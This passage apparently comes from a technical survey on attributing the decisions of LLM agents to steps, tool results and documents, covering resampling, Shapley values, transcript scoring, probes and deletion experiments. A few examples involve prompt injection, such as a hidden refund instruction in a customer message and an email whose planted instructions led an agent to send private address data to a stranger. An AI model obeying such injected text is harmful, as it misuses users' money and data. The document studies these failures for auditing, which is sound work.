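| a₁, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| a₂, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

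With fresh noise, resampling a₀ also flips a new coin for the retrieval. The retrieval and the tool call then each average 0.5, so the outcome averages 0.5, which is 0.50 below the actual run's outcome. Resampling the retrieval gives the same average. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so no cut-off on effect size can separate the irrelevant step from the decisive one.

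Common random numbers separate them. If a₀ changes but the retrieval reuses its original coin flip, nothing else changes and the effect is exactly 0. If the retrieval uses a new coin flip, it becomes 0 half the time. In those cases the tool call copies the 0 and the outcome falls from 1 to 0, so the average effect is −0.50. To measure the direct effect, the investigator holds the tool call at 1. The outcome then falls only to 0.5 in those cases, so the average effect is −0.25.

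Another remedy is to compare reruns with reruns. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test whether a model can repair another agent's failed run by replacing one action, and they subtract what they call a *paired placebo*:

Effect of a replacement = success rate after the replacement − success rate after replaying the agent's own action at the same step

The agent continues with fresh noise in both cases. On Mahale's chain, this comparison would give the four steps average effects of 0, −0.45, 0 and −0.05, so the irrelevant steps no longer appear to matter. When Canale and Soulis ran the placebo, restarting failed runs from a random step with the agent's own action, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without this comparison, a useless repair would have received credit for those successes.

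The problem with fresh noise therefore comes largely from comparing an average over many reruns with a single actual run. A placebo corrects the average, but establishing what would have happened in one particular run, with its own random draws, requires common random numbers.

### When a decisive step scores zero

On average, Mahale's tool call takes the opposite value from the retrieval in one run out of ten (9.74 percent of 20,000 simulated runs). In such a run, a retrieval of 1 makes the tool call 0, and with the same random draws, a retrieval of 0 makes the tool call 1. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the total effect of the retrieval with common random numbers is exactly 0, the same as for a step that nothing uses, although the retrieval's direct effect is still 0.25 in size.

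The total effect of zero is correct, since a different retrieval would not have changed the outcome in that run. The retrieval still influenced the outcome both directly and through the tool call, but these two effects had opposite signs and cancelled exactly. More reruns wouldn't reveal them, because the zero comes from this cancellation and not from sampling error.

Exact cancellation requires equal weights on the two routes, and Mahale chose equal weights as the worst case. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total effect in a reversed run would be 0.10 in size and the direct effect 0.30, so the total would still hide much of the retrieval's influence. Nobody knows how often full or partial cancellation happens in real agents. Mahale planned an experiment on a working system but had no access to one, so all the evidence comes from constructed chains like this one.

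The share of a step's effect that passes through later steps is also a poor summary when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. Mahale gives an example where the direct effect is −0.10 and the total effect is +0.30, so the mediated effect is +0.40, or 4/3 of the total. In a real run, a document could have opposing effects by supporting a payment while also prompting a later check to flag it. Mahale noticed the problem only after committing to a statistic based on this share, though mediation researchers had described it decades earlier. The proposed fix is to leave the share undefined in such cases and report how many there were.

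### Keeping the same luck after the text changes

Common random numbers are straightforward to use for a coin flip, but less so for a language model, which chooses among many tokens. A sampler can lay the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw a number, and take the token whose interval contains it. Suppose the model chooses between three search terms, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and a changed observation shifts these to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A draw of 0.5 gave B before the change but now gives C. B's probability is still 0.3, but its interval has moved from 0.3–0.6 to 0.1–0.4. When the two runs share a random draw, they choose the same term 60 percent of the time.

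A method called *maximal coupling* does better because it keeps the original token as often as the two sets of probabilities allow, which is 80 percent of the time in this example. In general, the rate of agreement is 1 minus the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set into the other. The method needs both the new probabilities and the original ones, which someone must have recorded or must recompute.

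Mahale compared the two methods on artificial probabilities with a distance of 0.18. Maximal coupling agreed 82 percent of the time in every test. The simple method agreed up to 63 percent of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but as little as 0.44 percent of the time with 100,000, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary. Even at 82 percent per token, ten tokens in a row would all agree only about 14 percent of the time. Both methods also assume that the model gives the same probabilities for the same text, but commercial services often don't.

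Some researchers already use a weaker form of shared randomness. *TRACER* (2026) describes a system that learns how much of each tool's output to keep in an agent's context. To check the system's predictions, the researchers reran the agent from a saved snapshot, both with the system's choices and with one tool's output kept in full. They used the same three random seeds for both conditions, which reduces noise in the comparison. But the original run did not share those seeds, so the result is an average effect from that snapshot, not a counterfactual for the original run.

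Estimating direct effects avoids the coupling problem by holding the later actions fixed, but those actions may make little sense after the change. If the retrieval in Mahale's chain changes from 1 to 0, the chance of a tool call of 1 is only 10 percent. Mahale recommends reporting this probability separately for reruns where the action changed. Averaging it with the reruns where nothing changed gives about 50 percent, regardless of how strongly the tool call depends on the retrieval.

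Real runs can diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that when researchers removed a web agent's chosen first action from its list of options, its next action matched the original run's only 28 percent of the time. Keeping the original second action fixed would have forced the agent, in most of those runs, to take an action it no longer chose, on a page that might not offer it.

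### Tools that always return the same answer

Resampling cannot measure the effect of a deterministic tool. Mahale shows this with a chain in which the tool call always copies the retrieval. Redrawing the call always gives the same value, so all three measures of its effect are exactly 0, although it still supplies half of the outcome. Mahale recommends reading each effect alongside the step's *change rate*, the share of redraws that gave a different action. If the change rate is zero, an effect of zero "is the absence of a measurement".

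Most ordinary code, including the refund function and a query on a saved copy of the order table, returns the same output whenever it gets the same input. An investigator who resampled the output of either step would therefore find no effect, even if the whole payment depended on it. Resampling the model's call to the tool may produce a different result, but this measures the effect of the model's choice of call rather than the effect of the tool step.

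To measure the effect of the tool's answer, the investigator has to replace the observation, and the choice of replacement can determine the result. Suppose the model pays with probability 0.95 if the delay is at least 5 days and 0.10 if it is shorter, and that 80 percent of the shop's past complaints were about delays under 5 days.

| Replacement for "6 days late" | Chance of payment | Change from 0.95 |
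|---|---|---|
| 4 days late | 0.10 | −0.85 |
| 12 days late | 0.95 | 0 |
| The delay from a random past complaint | 0.27 | −0.68 |

Each of the three figures is the correct answer to a different question, as with Shapley values computed from different baselines. The first compares this order with a parcel that just misses the threshold, and the last compares it with the shop's usual complaints. If the tool's code can be read, its path condition can help us choose a baseline, as it did when a solver found that 4 days was the nearest delay without a refund.

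The replacement also has to be consistent with the rest of the model's context. If the investigator changes the refund function's result from 20 to 10 while the context still shows a price of 200 and a rate of 10 percent, the model may respond to the contradiction. Changing the price to 100 before the function runs avoids this, but the price is also part of the model's input, so the measured effect no longer comes from the function alone.

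Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways researchers have edited an agent's history: correcting its errors, inserting new ones, attributing the same words to a different source, and substituting harmless text of the same length. The last helps show whether an effect comes from what a tool returned or just from the amount of text.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that call image tools. The researchers replaced the returned image with a corrupted one of the same dimensions. To study single steps, they held the earlier steps and the tool call fixed, used random crops as the replacement images, and averaged the results over three crops. They call the result a local estimate and don't claim it captures the tool call's full effect on the final answer.

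### The point of commitment

Shah noticed the problem with fresh noise before Mahale and dealt with it differently. Resampling an early, irrelevant step also gives the agent another chance at every later decision, so the step seems to matter. Once the decisive step has passed, resampling no longer helps. Shah therefore looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero.

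In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Resampling the lookup might prevent the refund, because the model would then make the decision again, but resampling the confirmation can't, because the refund has already been issued. Shah's tool correctly places the point of commitment at the decision rather than at the call that carried it out. It also identified the decisive step in a synthetic three-step model that Shah had designed to hinge on the middle step.

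The rule's result depends on how many reruns the investigator does. The tool call on Mahale's chain usually comes out differently in only one redraw out of ten. With 5 reruns, there is a 59 percent chance that none differs, in which case the rule could select an earlier step. With 100 reruns, at least one will almost certainly differ.

Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the chain and compared it with choosing the step with the largest total effect under common random numbers. Shah's rule chose the tool call in every run. The retrieval had the largest effect in 52 runs, so the two methods disagreed there. The other eight are presumably the runs in which the tool call reversed the retrieval. In those runs, the retrieval has an effect of 0 and the tool call has an effect of magnitude 0.45, so both methods choose the tool call.

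Mahale doesn't treat the disagreement as a mistake by either method. Shah's rule finds the last step at which a different choice could still have changed the outcome, which is useful for deciding where a person should approve the agent's actions. The largest effect under common random numbers identifies the step whose own action made the most difference, which is more useful for deciding what to fix. If the shop's search returned a withdrawn policy and the agent then paid, someone placing approvals might add one before payment, while someone choosing a fix might remove the old policy from the index. Canale and Soulis make the related point that a repair can succeed at a step that was not the earliest cause of the failure.

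### Steps that fail only together

Some failures require two mistakes. For example, the shop's search might return last year's policy, and a later step meant to check the date might miss the error. Either step could have prevented the wrong payment, so measuring their effects one at a time gives poor results. Each step looks fully responsible when the investigator corrects it and leaves the other mistake in place, but hardly seems to matter when the other step is resampled and goes right.

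Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for a bad outcome among the steps of a run. The score for each combination of steps is the chance of a bad outcome when those steps keep their actual actions and the agent redraws the rest. Shah tested this on a synthetic model with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if both of the first two go wrong. Shah reports Shapley values that total 0.91, which implies that each of those two steps goes wrong 30 percent of the time when redrawn.

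| Steps that keep their actual, bad action | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The first step raises the chance of failure by 0.21 if it joins before the second step and by 0.70 if it joins after. The average is 0.455, and the second step has the same average, so together they account for the full rise of 0.91. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third, with a total of 0.909. Resampling one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which add up to 1.61, much more than the full rise.

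Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah validated the tool on only two synthetic models. These tests show that the calculations recover a known answer in a simple case, but not that they would work on a long run with real tools.

The number of reruns is one obstacle. Shah samples random orders of the steps and reruns each combination even if it has come up before, because reusing an old estimate would make the confidence intervals too narrow. For a run of 20 steps, each order has 21 combinations, so 50 orders with 10 reruns per combination require 10,500 reruns.

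Shapley values can also depend on combinations of step values that could never occur. When Mahale's tool call always copies the retrieval, resampling the tool call shows no effect. Yet in a run where both were 1, its Shapley value is 0.125, compared with 0.375 for the retrieval. All of the tool call's credit comes from cases where it stays at 1 while the redrawn retrieval is 0, which that chain could never produce. In the refund example, this would mean holding the function's result at 20 after the database had returned a different price.

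## Experiments on fixed transcripts

Rerunning an agent from a changed step takes many trials, and each trial can diverge from the original run. Keeping the recorded transcript and testing only the model takes less compute. Researchers give the model different parts of the transcript and compute how likely it is to write the action it took in the original run. They run no tools, so the environment can't change between trials.

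Researchers can compute the probability of a whole action by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in it, without having the model write the action again.

### Revealing a run step by step

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score a run in two stages. They first split the transcript into components, each of which is one observation or one piece of the agent's own output, such as a tool call or its written reasoning. They show the model the first component, then the first two, and so on, and each time they compute the log-probability of the recorded action a:

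- ψᵢ = log p(a | components 1 to i)
- Gain of component i = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

With some invented figures, the refund run might look like this:

| Newest component | Probability of paying | Log-probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.02 | −3.91 | |
| Order record, 6 days late | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.69 |
| Refund policy | 0.60 | −0.51 | 2.71 |
| Function's result | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.46 |

The policy seems to matter about four times as much as the order record, partly because the agent retrieved the policy second. The policy raises the probability so much because the context already shows that the parcel was 6 days late. If the agent had retrieved the policy first, the order record would probably have had the larger gain. A Shapley value would average over both possible sequences, whereas this method uses only the one that occurred.

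The second stage looks for the important sentences within the components that had large gains. For a sentence s, "text so far" means everything up to and including its component:

- Drop = log p(a | text so far) − log p(a | text so far without s)
- Hold = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | text so far)
- Score = Drop + Hold

Drop is large if the action needs the sentence, and Hold is high if the sentence is enough by itself. The log-probability for the full text cancels when the two are added, so the score is the action's log-probability given only s minus its log-probability given everything except s. Hold helps with duplicate evidence. If the courier and the depot both report a delay of 6 days, deleting one report changes little, but either one alone still supports the payment. Hold is less helpful for evidence that works only in combination, since "6 days late" hardly suggests a payment when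 the policy and the complaint are missing.

Cutting off the transcript after the component also avoids a problem with simple deletion. If the agent later wrote a note that the parcel was 6 days late, deleting the original sentence from the whole transcript might have little effect, because the model could still read the note. The disadvantage is that researchers then score the payment at a point where the agent would not have made it, for example before it had calculated the amount.

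### Eight constructed runs

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B. They designed seven of the tasks themselves and took the web research question from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants.

| Task | What the agent did | Component with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Spending advice | recommended a $1,000 chair despite a frugal starting brief | user's report that an expensive laptop had paid off |
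| Parcel delivery | moved the drop-off to the garage | memory record of heavy rain and high risk |
| Fitness coaching | suggested low-impact exercises | its own earlier reply about a knee injury |
| Reading email | sent private address data to a stranger | email containing planted instructions |
| Questions about a memo | answered correctly | user's questions, with the memo also scoring high |
| Web research | gave a wrong answer, "Belarus" | first page of search results |
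| Writing a manual | invented the contents | user's own request |
| Adding up purchases | calculated the right total | file listing the purchases |

In the web research run, the agent had to find an article in an unknown language in one section of a library search engine and name the country the article came from. The agent searched several times without establishing the answer. Within the first search results, the highest-scoring sentences contained the title "Belarusian nation-building in times of war and revolution" and the label "BELARUSIAN". Nothing in the results showed that this article met the conditions in the question. Qian and colleagues conclude that a weak signal from the search tool outweighed the doubts the agent had expressed in its notes. The scores could also partly reflect repetition, because reading a word tends to make a model more likely to write it.

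To test the second stage, five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed most to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five marked. The sentence that the second stage ranked highest was among them 93.75 percent of the time. Simple deletion scored 81.25 percent, as did ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the results of many random deletions. These figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from 16 components, with a difference of two between the methods. The comparison measures agreement with people's expectations, and a model may have relied on something that no person would have marked.

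*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tested the first stage on a larger scale, and it did badly. The test used 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, each with an annotated source, and three small open models computed the gains. The component with the largest gain was the right source in 25.9, 6.5 and 0.1 percent of cases, depending on the model. The lowest figure is worse than random guessing, which suggests that some other part of the transcript almost always ranked first. The test was hard for this method because the models computing the gains had not taken the actions themselves, and because the questions concerned particular aspects of an action, while the gain applies to the whole action.

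### Graphs over the model's own text

A model often writes several sentences of reasoning before it acts, and an observation can influence the action through them. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include these indirect routes. They take any standard method for scoring how much each earlier piece of text influenced a later one, set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated piece add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of influences and I is the identity matrix, then:

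Total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A contains the direct influences, A² contains the influences that pass through one intermediate piece of text, and so on. Suppose the refund model first writes "this parcel qualifies" and then decides to pay. The delay has an influence of 0.7 on that note, and the policy has an influence of 0.3. The note has an influence of 0.8 on the decision, and the delay and the policy each have a direct influence of 0.1. The total influence of the delay on the decision is therefore 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66, and that of the policy is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. A method that counted only direct influence would give both a score of 0.1.

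Walker and Ewetz tested the method on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured the share of the relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. The graph raised this share in 17 of 20 comparisons. One of the larger gains was from 0.19 to 0.44, for Qwen 3 4B with scores from deleting sentences. They also deleted sentences in order of score, highest first, and measured how quickly the original answer became less likely. The graph did better in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, by 16 percent on average.

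None of these tests used tools, and it isn't obvious where a tool's output belongs in the graph, which contains only the prompt and the text that the model generates. A researcher could treat the output as extra prompt text, but then the graph would have no link from a tool call to its result. Removing negative scores also makes decisions harder to explain. A record that the customer had already received a refund should count against paying another, but it would get a score of zero. However, Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results considerably less accurate.

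### Comparing the wrong token with the right one

Negative scores are easier to interpret when the question is why a model chose one token over another. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, start from this difference:

Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of a correct alternative

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network to divide Δ, the mistaken token's logit minus the alternative's, among the tokens in the context. Tokens with positive shares favoured the mistake, and those with negative shares favoured the alternative. If the refund agent had wrongly refused to pay, an investigator could compare "refuse" with "pay" and check whether the delay had favoured "pay", as it should have.

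The method can handle long transcripts, unlike many tools for studying a model's internals. Tan and colleagues collected 300 transcripts of Qwen3-4B failing on GAIA2, an agent benchmark. The transcripts averaged 12,374 tokens. Four language models proposed the first token at which each run went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers kept a failure only if replacing that token put the run back on course and Qwen3-4B had favored the wrong token by odds of at least 2.7 to 1.

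Only 17 percent of the agent failures, or about 51, met these conditions. In most of these, the researchers could identify a plausible cause from the token scores alone. The most common cause was that the model gave too little weight to relevant text, often while giving too much to irrelevant text. These diagnoses rely on people's readings of heat maps, but a separate experiment supports the scores. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to turn the model away from its mistake.

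The selection limits how far the results generalize to agents as a whole, because it excluded the five out of six failures in which no single token met the conditions. Tan and colleagues suggest that later versions compare whole phrases or steps to cover errors that build up gradually.

### Features linked to tool decisions

Another way to use a model's internals is to look for activity that precedes a tool call. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, recorded activations from the last 32 tokens before each action. They passed these through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, on these features to predict whether the step needed a tool.

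The probe was right in 75.3 percent of test steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4 percent for Gemma 3 27B. A second probe predicted whether the next tool call carried low, medium or high risk, with 90.3 percent accuracy for GPT-OSS and 88.5 percent for Gemma. The GPT-OSS result is only 1.5 points better than always predicting "low", which would have scored 88.8 percent because 876 of the 987 tool calls in that test were low-risk.

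Tatsat and Shater then set the most important features to zero, using ten steps per model. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features changed the first probe's answer in 4 of the 10 steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed it in only 1 of the 10. They changed the probe's input, not the model's activity, so the experiment shows which features the probe relies on. They acknowledge that it doesn't show whether those features cause the model to call a tool, and leave that test to future work. Probes trained on the raw activations were more accurate on the test steps than probes trained on the features. The argument for using features is that people can inspect them, although labels such as "numerical values, sequences" don't explain much about a tool decision.

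Other researchers have changed the model's behaviour directly. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. When the researchers replaced the trained model's activations with a reconstruction built from learned features, its tool-call accuracy rose by an average of 31 percentage points. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the decision to a direction in the model's activations that works across different tools and kinds of request. The agent's standard instructions make the model more likely to call a tool, but the content of a request can suppress this tendency.

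These studies explain why a model does or doesn't call a tool, but they don't identify the observation that led to the call. To find that observation, a researcher would have to trace the features back to the text in the transcript, perhaps with relevance propagation.

### Models behind an interface

The methods described so far need the model's probabilities or activations, and a company that sells access to a model may provide neither. Liu and colleagues instead have a small open model read the transcript. They also require the investigator to ask a specific question, because different aspects of an action can have different sources. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, a policy may explain why it was allowed to cancel, while the reservation number came from the customer.

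From the question, their software writes an alternative action that leaves out the aspect being investigated. It computes how strongly the small model prefers the real action to the alternative, and then how sensitive that preference is to each token in the transcript:

Token score = size of the gradient × exp(similarity to the question ÷ τ)

The number τ controls how much the similarity matters. The method ranks the steps by the sum of their token scores, adjusted for length. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the small model, while the methods that delete or reveal text piece by piece take 41 to 64 forward passes.

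In the full system, three small models rank the steps, and a fourth chooses among their top candidates when they disagree. It found the right source for 64.5 percent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that read the transcripts directly, found it for 60.4 percent. The averages hide large differences between types of question:

| Question | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
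|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in the tool call come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The small models did worst on questions about where a value came from. In 73.3 percent of their errors on these questions, they picked a later mention of the value. In one run, the ZIP code 77242 first appeared in a tool's response at step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent had reused it. Some of the reference answers are also open to dispute. Reviewers flagged 246 of the benchmark's 1,396 sources because another source was plausible, then discussed them and agreed on an answer.

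Liu and colleagues examined whether one model can explain another's action, using runs by an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, so that they could also compute scores from the acting model itself. Some of the smaller models were much less likely than Qwen3.5-9B to take the same actions, yet they found the annotated sources more reliably. The scores therefore seem to reflect which parts of the transcript provide a basis for the action, which a reader could also judge, rather than what happened inside the acting model. Liu and colleagues make no causal claim about that model. An auditor can still use the ranking to decide what to read first, but needs other evidence to conclude that the agent would have acted differently without a given document.

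### Joining the model to the tool

Tracing the amount of the refund from the order record to the payment requires three links:

1. From the observation to the argument of the tool call, inside the model. The record gave a price of 200, and the model wrote 200 in its call to the refund function.
2. From the argument to the result, through the code. The function multiplied 200 by 0.1 and returned 20.
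3. From the result to the next action, inside the model. The model read 20 and paid that amount.

An investigator can join them by following a specific change. To find out what would have happened if the price in the record had been 100, the investigator edits the record in the transcript and finds that the model would write 100 in the function call with probability 0.98. The investigator can tell from the code, without running it, that the function would then return 10. Given the new price and result, the model pays 10 with probability 0.95. The chance that the change passes through all three links is 0.98 × 1 × 0.95, or about 0.93.

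This calculation multiplies conditional probabilities, so it avoids the errors of the rescale rule, which has to divide credit in proportion to changes in numbers. A complete answer would also add the routes through every other argument the model might have written. This is practical when the model passes on a price, because there are few plausible ways to write it, but not when the model writes a search query, which could be worded in far too many ways.

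Without the link through the code, the model's scores can also be misleading. If the shop capped refunds at 15, changing the price from 200 to 180 would almost certainly change the argument, and changing the function's result would change the payment, so both links inside the model would look strong. But the function would return 15 for either price, so changing the price would not affect the amount paid.

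Liu and colleagues test the first link in this chain with their benchmark's question about where values came from, but they check the answers against annotations instead of changing the observation. Developers can also record the link in advance. In *ToolLIFT* (2026), a system for planning tool calls, the model writes each argument either as a direct value or as a reference to an earlier tool's output. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of recording methods that tracking where arguments came from can miss a wrong interpretation of a tool's output. If the database gave the delay in hours and the model passed the 6 on as days, the reference would be correct but the refund would be wrong.

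The evidence for the second link comes mostly from program analysis of ordinary software. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the larger benchmarks for agents, with more than 1,300 runs, each annotated with the main cause of a chosen action. The benchmark can't test the second link because it treats each tool call and its result as a single unit. Qian and colleagues' tool-driven runs test the third link on a small scale. In the run that added up purchases, for example, the file rows containing the quantities and prices scored highest.

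*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) comes closer to testing the whole chain. It describes NeuroTaint, which follows content from its source through tool calls and stored memory to a later sensitive action. In 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks, 92 percent of the flows NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 94 percent of the real flows. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.93, compared with 0.52 for an earlier tracker called FIDES. The researchers created the benchmark themselves because they knew of no existing one for this purpose.

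NeuroTaint follows content that the model has rewritten or summarised by looking for shared words and similar meanings. It uses this similarity as a proxy for the links inside the model, but text can be similar without being dependent, or dependent without being similar. The words "6 days late" look little like a payment of 20, even though the payment depended on them. A model could also ignore a document and still write something similar to it. The test therefore helps track whether content reached an action, but it doesn't establish how much the action depended on that content.

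### Searches that were never made

In the run that ended with "Belarus", a researcher could delete the misleading title from the first search results and compute how the model's next action would change. The model might become more likely to search again with different words, and the researcher could have it write the new query. But the transcript doesn't contain the results of that query, because the agent never ran it. The results might have included the right article, or another misleading one.

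The later observations in a transcript come from the queries that the agent actually made. If a document is edited but those observations are kept, the score is based partly on search results that the agent might never have seen after the edit. The score can measure how much the document directly supported the final answer, but not how it affected the answer by changing the agent's later searches. A bridge document, which matters mainly because it leads the agent to another document, can therefore score low even if the run depended on it.

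This limit doesn't matter if the edit would leave the next tool call unchanged, which an investigator can check from the model's probabilities. If the call would change and the tool is a closed search engine, the investigator has to run the new search to get its results, and the index may have changed since the original run.

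## Experiments that change a tool result and rerun the agent

A researcher who controls the search engine can run a query that the agent never made and see what the agent does with the results. Several groups have rerun agents in this way. Some changed the list of tools, while others changed one retrieved document or one action. Some also reran the agent with nothing changed to measure how much its behaviour varies anyway.

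### Taking tools away

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, treats an agent's tools as the players in a Shapley calculation. The software gives the agent a question with all its tools available and saves the response. It then asks the same question with some of the tools missing and scores each new response:

Value of a set of tools = similarity between the response with only those tools and the response with all of them

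The similarity comes from embeddings and is close to 1 when two responses mean nearly the same thing. Each tool's score is its Shapley value on this measure.

Eight tools have 256 possible subsets. AgentSHAP always tests removing each tool by itself, then tests a random sample of the other subsets. Horovicz sampled half of them, which takes about 130 runs per question.

The experiments were small and used GPT-4o-mini with questions from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools such as a calculator, a stock price lookup and a Wikipedia search. In one, Horovicz scored three tools on nine questions and repeated the procedure three times. The expected tool always ranked first. For the question "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator's score ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 between repeats. Horovicz reports an average cosine similarity of 0.945 between the sets of scores, but when one tool dominates, this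 measure can stay high even if the scores change noticeably. For example, scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have a similarity of 0.97 to scores of 0.74, 0.13 and 0.13. AgentSHAP also tests most of the eight possible subsets of three tools, which left little room for sampling error.

In another experiment, Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm and a hotel booking service. The expected tool had an average score of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones, and it scored highest for six of the seven questions. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. That result is nearly guaranteed, because AgentSHAP computes its scores partly from the same tests, in which one tool is removed at a time.

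The scores measure how much the response changes, not whether it gets worse. GPT-4o-mini can probably work out (5+6)*3 without help, so the calculator may score highly because the response reads differently without it. When the original answer is wrong, the tools that helped produce it get the credit.

Removing a tool is also a different intervention from changing what it returns. If the shop removed the document search from its refund agent, the model would see a shorter list of tools from the first step and could plan differently. It might refuse to decide, or rely on what it learned about refund policies in training. Comparing runs with and without the search measures the value of having a search at all. The search would probably score highly whether it returned last year's policy or the current one, so the score can't show that the wrong document was responsible.

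Changing a tool's result and removing the tool can give opposite answers. Changing the delay from 6 days to 12 has no effect on the payment, while removing the order database would probably prevent it. Even a tool the agent never called can get a score, because its description was in the prompt. Rerunning the agent with a live payment tool could pay the same customer dozens of times, so a shop would need to run these experiments on a disposable copy of its systems.

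### Deleting one document at a time

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) made a much narrower change. They deleted a single document from the agent's search results and reran the agent from that step, repeating this for each document the agent read. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which most questions need facts from two articles. It searches an index of Wikipedia paragraphs that the researchers run themselves. It can search up to four times, and each search shows it up to ten paragraphs.

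For one question, the agent had to find the political party of the 6th governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills to help with global warming. The first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the 6th governor, from 2002 to 2010, but didn't include her party. The agent put her name in its next query, which returned a passage that did.

A conventional test would call the first passage useless. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran such a test by giving a model the question and a single document, with no earlier searches, and measuring how much the document improved the answer. They compared this one-off usefulness with three changes between the original run and the rerun:

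- Answer change = accuracy of the original answer − accuracy of the rerun's answer
- Search change = quality of the original's next search − quality of the rerun's next search
- Effort change = turns in the rerun − turns in the original

Accuracy is the overlap in words with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. Search quality also runs from 0 to 1, and is higher when the articles needed for the answer rank near the top. A positive change means that the document helped. The researchers put each change on a scale from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values they observed, and added the results:

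Causal usefulness = (answer change + 1)/2 + (search change + 1)/2 + (effort change + 2)/5

A deletion that changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so a document counts as causally useful if deleting it scores above 1.4. This gives effort a fair amount of weight. A deletion that adds one turn and changes nothing else scores 1.6. If the deletion also improved the answer's accuracy by 0.3, the score would be 1.45, and the document would still count as useful.

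The method produced 23,322 observations, which divide as follows:

| | Causally useful | Not causally useful |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the one-off reader | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Didn't help the one-off reader | 35.7% | 61.0% |

The rank correlation between the two kinds of usefulness was −0.026, which is practically zero. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the term *bridge documents* for the 35.7 percent that scored above 1.4 without helping the one-off reader, and argue that their value lies in what they led the agent to search for next. But some may be in this group only because the rerun took an extra turn, whatever the agent searched for.

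Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn against reading much into the size of the bridge group, the 35.7 percent of documents that were causally useful but did not help the one-off reader. Only 3.3 percent of documents helped that reader, whose accuracy averaged 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without one. About 36.9 percent were causally useful. If the two properties were independent, the bridge group would contain 0.967 × 0.369, or about 35.6 percent, of the documents. Its size therefore adds nothing to the finding of near-zero correlation.

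As a robustness check, the researchers replaced the one-off reader with two standard relevance scores from search engines. They kept the 9,600 observations on which both scores were high or both were low, and dropped the other 59 percent. Documents with low relevance that were causally useful made up 27.2 percent of the total. Again, this is close to the 27.0 percent expected if relevance and usefulness were independent. The check still shows that the weak reader wasn't the only reason for the low correlation. The researchers also withdrew an apparent finding that bridge documents become more common in longer runs, because the number of turns is part of the score.

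They then looked for the mechanism in the Lingle example. Names and topics concentrated in the relevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for those found only in irrelevant documents. This fits their explanation, but a name already in the question would tend to appear in both the relevant documents and the next query. A more direct test, which used a stricter threshold of 1.6, counted against their explanation. Of the names and topics in bridge documents, 3.2 percent reached the next query, compared with 4.5 percent of those in documents that were useless on both measures. The researchers regard the question as unresolved.

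### What an unchanged rerun would add

For these reruns, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most probable token each time, and kept the hardware the same. They acknowledge that a language model still isn't exactly reproducible, but expect the remaining noise to have little effect on results from tens of thousands of observations. They don't report any reruns without deletions, so the size of this noise is unknown.

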